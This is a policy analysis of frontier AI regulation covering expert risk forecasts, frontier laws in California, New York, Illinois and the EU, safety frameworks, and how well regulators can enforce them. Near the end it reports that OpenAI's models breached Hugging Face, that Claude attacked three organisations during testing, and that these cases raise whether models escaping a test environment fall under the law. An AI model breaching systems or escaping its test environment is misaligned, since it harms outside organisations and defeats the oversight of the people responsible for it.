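The average probability of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% in the first version and 12% in the second. For weapons and cyberattacks it fell from 21% to 12%, and for power centralization from 18% to 11%. The risk from competition between developers or states had the largest proportional drop, from about 17% to 7%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

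On these figures, pragmatic policy would remove somewhat less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, whereas the biorisk panel thought its bundle would remove nearly all of the risk that AI added. This gap is not very surprising, because the biorisk bundle was much more specific and, with its ban on open weights, probably stricter than most people's idea of pragmatic policy. The bundle was also chosen specifically for biorisk, while dangerous capabilities include deception and self-replication, against which DNA screening is useless.

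Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short because they thought details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people's answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined compulsory audits and another a few more voluntary commitments. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, so the study cannot support crediting a country for any particular one.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, nevertheless lists rules and enforcement systems among its implications. The reasoning is that a developer who slows down for safety bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit, so companies have reasons not to act unless someone makes them. This argument about incentives may well be correct, but the forecasts neither test it nor depend on it.

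One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards cannot solve this, and point to competition policy and labour protections. A state could therefore do well on testing and laboratory security and still do little to reduce this part of catastrophic risk.

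### How much are these judgements worth?

People who answer long surveys about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts and got complete answers from a quarter of them. Experts from industry, who are the most likely to know how an audit would go inside a company, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% (six people) of those who took part. Saeri and colleagues could track the response to 826 of their invitations, and 20% of these led to a completed survey. They also let experts nominate themselves. Of their panel, 79% came from Europe or North America.

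This kind of selection may inflate estimates of the danger. Its effect on estimates of what safeguards achieve is harder to guess, since worried people may be more hopeful about regulation or more pessimistic about anything short of a ban.

The samples are too small to support fine rankings. Even if the 76 participants had been a random sample of all experts, a figure of 75% agreement would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a gap of a few points between audits and risk assessments means little. One person made up 4% of the RAND panel. The MIT study was larger, but only 34 to 163 people rated each risk, and the 95% confidence interval for power centralization ran from 12% to 25%.

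Experts on one risk aren't necessarily experts on another. All 76 of Uuk's participants rated the measures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only about 12 specialised in those risks. The ratings of specialists in other subjects, such as elections, counted equally.

Researchers could rely more on generalist forecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but less technical knowledge. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than these forecasters do. In the biorisk study, however, the two groups gave similar answers about how AI capabilities would raise the risk, which is mildly reassuring. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, leaves open whether forecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. The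 participants also discussed using language models in place of experts, but some were concerned that nobody has properly validated this.

In the most direct test of these experts so far, AI advanced faster than they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the median participant expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also achieved strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats earlier than predicted.

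This makes the 0.3% baseline hard to use, because the experts gave it while expecting weaker models in 2028 than already existed in 2025. They also put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and that figure now seems the better starting point. But they may have chosen 1.5% because they assumed that a model able to pass such a test could help an attacker in the laboratory. Since a model passed so early, the test may have been a poorer sign of danger than they thought, in which case 1.5% is too high.

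This affects the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% less, because that fall depends on AI having a certain capability, regardless of when it gains it. But it still depends on the safeguards working against the models that exist at the time. People who underestimated how quickly models would improve may also have overestimated how long protection against jailbreaks would last. Uuk and colleagues collected their ratings even earlier, in August 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. An audit good enough for those models might miss what a much more capable one can do.

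## Do binding rules change what developers do more than voluntary commitments?

Uuk's participants rated each measure assuming the law required it. But much of what developers do about catastrophic risk began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises they have no legal duty to keep. How much a legal duty adds depends partly on how detailed it is.

A precise voluntary commitment may demand more of a developer than a vague statute, at least until the developer withdraws it. Suppose a statute requires developers to take "appropriate" precautions against biological misuse. It has legal force, but a company can argue that almost anything it does is appropriate. Now suppose a company voluntarily promises to hold back any model that outside testers can jailbreak within 100 hours. The company could withdraw that promise next week, but while it stands, a journalist could tell whether the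 company had broken it. Assessing a country's binding AI law therefore requires knowing what a developer would have to do to break it.

### Principles and specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, which state an aim such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether the company followed the protocol. But they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles apply even to dangers that no prescribed test covers, but the regulator has to work out, case by case, what "safe" requires.

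For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start mostly with principles and become more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to oversee compliance closely and governments to urgently build their expertise.

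A state that passes the principles without the oversight has adopted only the easy part of this proposal. If the incentives differ, developers will tend to interpret the principles in their own favour when no one checks.

### Which models does a threshold catch?

Even a strict rule has no effect on a model outside its scope. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, New York and Illinois share California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

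A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

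Lawmakers use computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 requires the department that reviews its definitions to consider whether companies can apply them in advance and whether outsiders can verify the result.

The measure can cover models it shouldn't and miss ones it should cover. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described the criticism that a fixed threshold catches routine models and overlooks smaller, more efficient ones. The Center for Data Innovation warned in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models.

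Efficiency gains are probably the more serious problem for catastrophic risk. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. A model with that capability would then be well below the American threshold but just as dangerous.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If a developer trains a model on answers from another company's model, the definition does not mention the computing power that went into that other model. It also does not count the computing power a model uses when it runs, even though many models can solve harder problems when given more time.

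The three state laws also limit their main duties to companies with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product on sale yet could train a model above the threshold without having to write a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

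Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so it matters who can change it. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update the definitions, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new statute, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities warrant it. The European design therefore seems better, provided that officials notice which models to designate.

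### What the main laws require

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate addresses the danger directly, but the Act does not specify how far developers must reduce it.

The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Companies that sign it must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They also commit to deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to going ahead with a model only if they judge that it meets their criteria, which leaves them considerable discretion. But a company cannot satisfy the Act by writing a weak framework and following it, because the duty to mitigate applies whatever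 the framework contains. Meta, which declined to sign the Code in 2025, has the same duty and must show compliance in some other way.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law does not set a maximum level of risk. Companies can choose their methods and standards but must then adhere to their commitments (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*). A developer that promised only to "consider" extra safeguards would therefore comply by considering them. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether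 they follow their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required developers to limit the risk itself, by barring them from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law.

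Her objection has some merit, because nobody has settled what counts as an unreasonable risk from a frontier model. But courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, and the amendments removed the prohibition rather than making it more specific. In exchange, New York got a slightly more demanding description, since the amending bill requires frameworks to explain "in detail" how a developer handles each subject (New York State Senate, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make further rules and could use it to require specifics.

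From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to follow a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

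| Law | Must the developer reduce the risk? | Must it follow its own framework? | Regular outside audit? | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but to no stated level | Yes, if it has signed the Code | Not in the Act itself | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | No | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Yes | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes, every year | January 2028 |

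*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the Illinois audit tests whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with undemanding standards could therefore pass easily.

### How much do the frameworks promise?

The three state laws give legal force to whatever frameworks developers write, so the laws' effect depends heavily on how good those frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organization SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so developers could write much better frameworks by adopting each other's practices.

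The wording was often loose on the most important points. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their models' risk relative to what competitors had already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

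The percentages depend on the researchers' own judgement and on a demanding benchmark that SaferAI staff helped to design. They also measure only what companies have written, and a company may do more than that. But the written text is what matters under a law that holds companies to it.

A company's safety framework can contain very little to enforce. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the provisions of the April 2025 version by how strongly they pushed the company towards an action. They concluded that the framework requested evaluations in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) but did not strictly demand any. It also let OpenAI's chief executive reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers, or decide without them, subject to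 oversight by a board committee that he co-led.

They argue in part that the framework is only a PDF and cannot compel anyone. A law like SB 53 largely solves this problem by requiring the company to follow its framework. But such a law would not stop the chief executive from overruling the advisers, because the framework gives him that power and he would be complying with it when he used it.

Companies can also change their voluntary commitments. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training or deploying more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic dropped this commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and critics cited the decision in November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world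 could end up less safe.

That may be true of a company acting alone. But a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would. An observer should give little weight to a promise that the company will withdraw once its competitors are close behind.

SB 53 was already in force but did not prohibit the change, because it lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That requirement is still an improvement on purely voluntary frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some of these had become weaker without a clear explanation. A legal minimum would have restricted Anthropic's competitors too, at least those within the state's jurisdiction, and so would have weakened the company's main reason for abandoning the promise.

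Even the duty to follow a framework may be hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, notes that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

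California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and its main complaint was that some did not report consistently. The law therefore probably has the most effect on large developers that would otherwise publish little or nothing, and the least on the most careful companies. Crowell & Moring reports that one company designed a new voluntary governance framework specifically to match the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the laws seem to be influencing what companies write. There is much less evidence on whether they have changed how companies test or protect their models. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the equivalent duties in the other two states have not begun.

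### The promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments have a longer record. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from AI companies, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on whether their public conduct matched these commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, which is especially relevant to catastrophic risk, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

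Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences. The study identified this as a flaw in the scheme, because the government had created no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done, and many commitments were so vague that it was unclear what would fulfil them.

The six best performers, which each scored at least 60%, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with frontier safety. They may have been the companies most inclined to do what they promised anyway, so their high scores do not show that the commitments worked, either. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what the same companies would have done without them.

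The Trump administration has tried a more specific set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

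The Accord sets dates and requires auditors, so compliance is much easier to check than it was under the 2023 commitments. Observers will know in January whether each company has an auditor. The audits' value will depend on the standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company that dislikes the standards can leave the Accord without breaking any law.

### What happened in the chemical industry

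Chemical companies faced a similar choice after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose codes covered pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members had to adopt the codes, but in its early years the programme had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

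King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They took the emissions that American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme had tended to pollute more than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and change very little.

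The planning laws that Bennear studied also let factories design their own measures but made planning compulsory, and emissions fell more in states that had them. This fits the view that legal force matters even when a rule leaves the details to companies. It isn't proof, because the two studies covered different factories, and the states that passed planning laws may have differed from other states in ways that also reduced pollution.

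A later study of Responsible Care, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), complicates the lesson. It examined nearly 3,000 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 69%, after adjusting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. The paper's explanation is that companies bear more of the harm from accidents than from pollution. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions.

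If this explanation is right, voluntary commitments should work best against AI failures that are expensive for the developer, such as an agent that deletes customers' data. They should work less well against a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, because almost all of the harm would fall on other people and no company could pay for the damage. Theft of model weights is somewhere in between. The developer loses valuable property, but the public bears most of the danger from what the thief does with it, so security that is good enough for the company may be too weak to protect the public.

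### Are promises a good way to start?

Supporters of voluntary schemes can point to their speed. The 2023 commitments came more than two years before the first American frontier law. The Accord gives companies three months to hire auditors, while the audit duty in Illinois begins about eighteen months after the governor signed it. Models are improving so fast that this fifteen-month difference is a long time, and an imperfect audit in 2027 could catch a problem that a better audit in 2028 would find too late.

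Adaptability is a weaker argument against binding rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. These are good reasons to avoid rigid technical rules, but a binding law can still let companies revise their methods, as SB 53 does.

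The best argument for voluntary commitments may be that they give lawmakers a much clearer idea of what to require. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues later scored, and both the EU's Code and SB 53 then used such documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in US state bills.

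But laws based on voluntary commitments can also have the same limits. New York's legislature at first included an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The remaining requirements were close to what leading developers were already doing.

California may now go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight in November 2026. The proposal would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. If the legislature agrees, developers in California will have to meet safety standards they did not write themselves. How much that changes what they do will depend on how strict the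 standards are and whether the state can tell when a company fails to meet them.

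## Can the regulator enforce the rules it has?

The EU AI Act's duties for frontier developers began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the European Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. How much those powers achieve depends on the office's enforcement capacity, which has seven parts that an outsider can check:

- The mandate should cover the relevant hazards and developers. The statute shows part of this, and the first serious incident may reveal the gaps.
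- Independence means that neither the industry nor politicians can bend the regulator's findings. It helps to know who can dismiss its head, who sets its budget and whether it publishes unwelcome results.
- Technical staff are people who can test a frontier model or notice what a company's test report leaves out. Total headcount is a poor guide to their number.
- The budget has to pay for those people and their computing power, so the useful comparison is with the cost of the work.
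- Powers to demand information and inspect are worth most if refusal carries a penalty and the regulator can examine the model itself.
- Penalties matter in relation to what a company could gain from a breach.
- A record of use consists of actual requests, inspections, orders and fines, with their dates.

### Two regulators and two evaluators

The EU AI Office and California's enforcers are regulators, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) only evaluate models. The US government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

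*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers, which increase in severity. The office can require a developer to hand over documents. If these are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model with outside experts and demand access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding.

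According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's SB 53. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Because Cal OES can't seek penalties itself, enforcement depends on how well it works with the Attorney General.

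| Body | Role | Can it compel information? | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Regulator | Yes, including access to models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests to two developers |
| California's Attorney General and Cal OES | Regulators | Yes, through required reports and subpoenas | $1 million per violation | A subpoena to OpenAI |
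| UK AISI | Evaluator | No, it relies on agreements | None | Tests of more than 30 models |
| US CAISI | Evaluator | No, companies take part voluntarily | None | Tests of models, though it has stopped publishing the results |

An evaluator can find a danger that a regulator would have missed, but someone else has to stop the developer if it tries to release the model anyway.

### Staff and money

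Before its new powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a reply to the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that in August, 71 people worked in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027.

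That would make 111 staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200, and the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These targets are rough guesses, since nobody has enforced rules like these before, but the planned staff falls well short of both. Christoph adds that the recent changes to the AI Act gave the office more systems to supervise.

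Pay is only one reason the EU AI Office struggles to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical workers at the top AI companies can earn seven figures. The office can also hire only EU citizens, and its recruitment takes months, so candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

The British institute, AISI, has had fewer of these recruiting problems than the AI Office, the body with the strongest powers. AISI can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. AISI now has over 100 technical staff, according to its parent department, DSIT. It has the strongest technical team, but it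 has no power to order a developer to do anything.

CAISI has neither advantage. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes a share of a temporary loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do. It also estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them and leave almost nothing for computing power.

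CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise its funding to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which would cover only the basic version. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need.

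An agency's total budget can be a misleading measure of its capacity to regulate AI. In California, the governor's budget gives Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions for 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, but that money also pays for disaster recovery, earthquake safety and large federal grants. To judge the state's capacity for AI, a reader needs to know how many of those staff can tell a serious incident report from a trivial one.

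### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion could gain €1 billion by breaking a rule, perhaps by skipping months of safety work to release a model before its competitors. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance that the Commission catches the developer and fines it the full amount is greater than two thirds.

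A probability of two thirds would be hard to reach, because the Commission would have to notice the breach, prove it and defend the full fine in court. If these steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a probability above 87%. At 70% each, p would be 34% and the expected fine about €0.5 billion, half of what the developer gained. If the Commission imposed only half the maximum fine, or €750 million, the developer would profit from breaking the rule even if punishment were certain.

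Legislators can strengthen deterrence by raising the fine or making punishment more likely. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, allows fines of 6% of turnover. A fine at that rate would deter the developer in the example even if the chance of punishment were only one in three. Making punishment more likely requires staff who can recognise a breach and prove it, so staffing affects deterrence as much as the size of the fine does.

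California's penalties are far smaller. They would exceed a $1 billion gain only if the company paid the maximum for more than 1,000 separate violations.

The European formula also has weak spots. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access is 1% of turnover, which is €500 million in the example. A developer whose documents would prove a breach carrying a €1.5 billion fine might therefore withhold them, although the refusal would be obvious and the investigation could continue. A laboratory funded by investors, with almost no sales, faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which may be less than it spends on one training run.

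The calculation also leaves out consequences that could deter a developer more than the fine. If a fifth of the company's sales were in the EU, losing access to that market for three months would cost it €2.5 billion in revenue. Customers and investors may also leave a company after a public finding that it cut corners on safety. Christoph argues that large platforms began to take the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and opening cases, before it had fined anyone.

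Legal liability also gives companies a reason to follow the rules, since people harmed by a breach may be able to sue. This incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A disaster that costs €100 billion and one that costs €10 trillion may be equally ruinous for the company.

Other omitted factors make deterrence harder. A developer benefits from an early release immediately but may not be fined until years after the breach. It may also expect to gain much more than €1 billion if it believes that whoever builds the most capable systems first will dominate the industry. If the expected gain exceeds €1.5 billion, the fine alone cannot deter the developer, even if it is certain to be imposed.

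### What safety inspections achieved in California

Companies don't always weigh fines in this way, so the effects of inspections matter too. The best evidence on these effects comes from ordinary workplaces. Inspections are hard to study because regulators usually inspect places that have just had accidents. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so inspections can look more effective than they are.

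Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

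The inspections did no detectable harm to the firms. About 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed by 2006, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimates for sales were much less precise, and a fall of 8% is consistent with the data.

The same safety rules applied to both groups, so the study isolates the effect of enforcement. It complements the research on Responsible Care and on planning laws, which compared different kinds of rule. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) suggested that inspections might work by making firms fix violations, giving them information or making them more aware of safety. Only the first depends much on the threat of a penalty.

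This may carry over only partly to frontier AI. A factory inspector can recognize an unguarded saw and knows how to make it safe, but an inspector at an AI developer may not know which test result should cause alarm, and the developer may not know either. AI catastrophes are also too rare to count in the way injuries were.

With 818 workplaces, researchers could use random selection to separate cause from coincidence, but half a dozen frontier developers are too few for a convincing trial. Having so few developers means the regulator could station inspectors at every one all year round. But it also gives each developer more bargaining power, and officials who see the same few people every week may come to share their view of what is reasonable.

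Inspectors often make firms keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Levine and his co-authors therefore used workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs. Reports of AI incidents could mislead in the same way, and nobody yet has a comparable second source to check them against.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

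The Commission's first real case began before it had its enforcement powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has said that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

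Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

This is a reasonable start for a new regulator. The requests went to two of the most important developers within three months of the powers taking effect. But the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the case is little evidence of whether the AI Office could find a breach that a developer wanted to hide. The office has launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and this may become its best source for such cases.

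Fines are probably a long way off. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. The team that ran those cases was also larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

A larger obstacle is that the AI Act may not apply at all. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether it applies (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Stanciuc reports the opposing argument that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, even though the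 failure occurred during internal research.

The lawyers have a point, since a research exemption that disappeared whenever an experiment went wrong would give researchers little certainty. But the exemption is presumably meant to let companies experiment without burdening anyone else, and outside organisations had not agreed to take part in these experiments. A court may eventually have to decide.

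If the exemption covers these incidents, the AI Office will have little authority over dangers that arise before release, when a developer could first lose control of a model. Its inspection power and 3% fine would then be useless against one of the main hazards the Act names.

### What California still has to build

California's SB 53 had a similar gap and did not cover OpenAI's hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An enforcer with broad legal powers can sometimes act where a specialised law does not apply, though it may struggle to find a rule that the company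 broke.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 published in November 2026, lists what California still has to do a year after the law passed. The state must decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. It also needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, better assurance that developers report enough about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

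These gaps affect the chance of punishment in the deterrence calculation. If nobody sorts the incident reports well, an important one may go unread. Without independent evaluators, the state has to rely on the developer's own account of what a model can do.

The mandatory standards that Governor Newsom proposed in November could widen the gap before they narrow it, because the state would have more to verify. In September, he had already told state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

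### Dependence on the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery if officials rely on companies for information, expect to work for them later, or come to see problems as the companies do.

Frontier AI makes this dependence on industry hard to avoid. Developers keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors, and the Institute for Progress found that policymakers' briefings are infrequent and often sanitised. The people who can fill the gap have mostly gained their expertise in the industry. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

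People also move in the other direction. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had joined Cal OES and another had joined Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone softened their advice. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", which may be the only realistic way to get them. But officials on a short tour know that their next employer may be a company whose model they are testing.

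A rule against hiring from industry would probably do more harm than good, because a regulator that can't understand the evidence has to accept the company's interpretation of it. Better safeguards would be a waiting period before officials join a company they have overseen, a ban on officials working on a former employer's models, and enough computing power for the regulator to run its own tests. Legal powers also help. AISI needs developers' continued agreement to get access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, whereas the AI Office can fine a company that denies it access.

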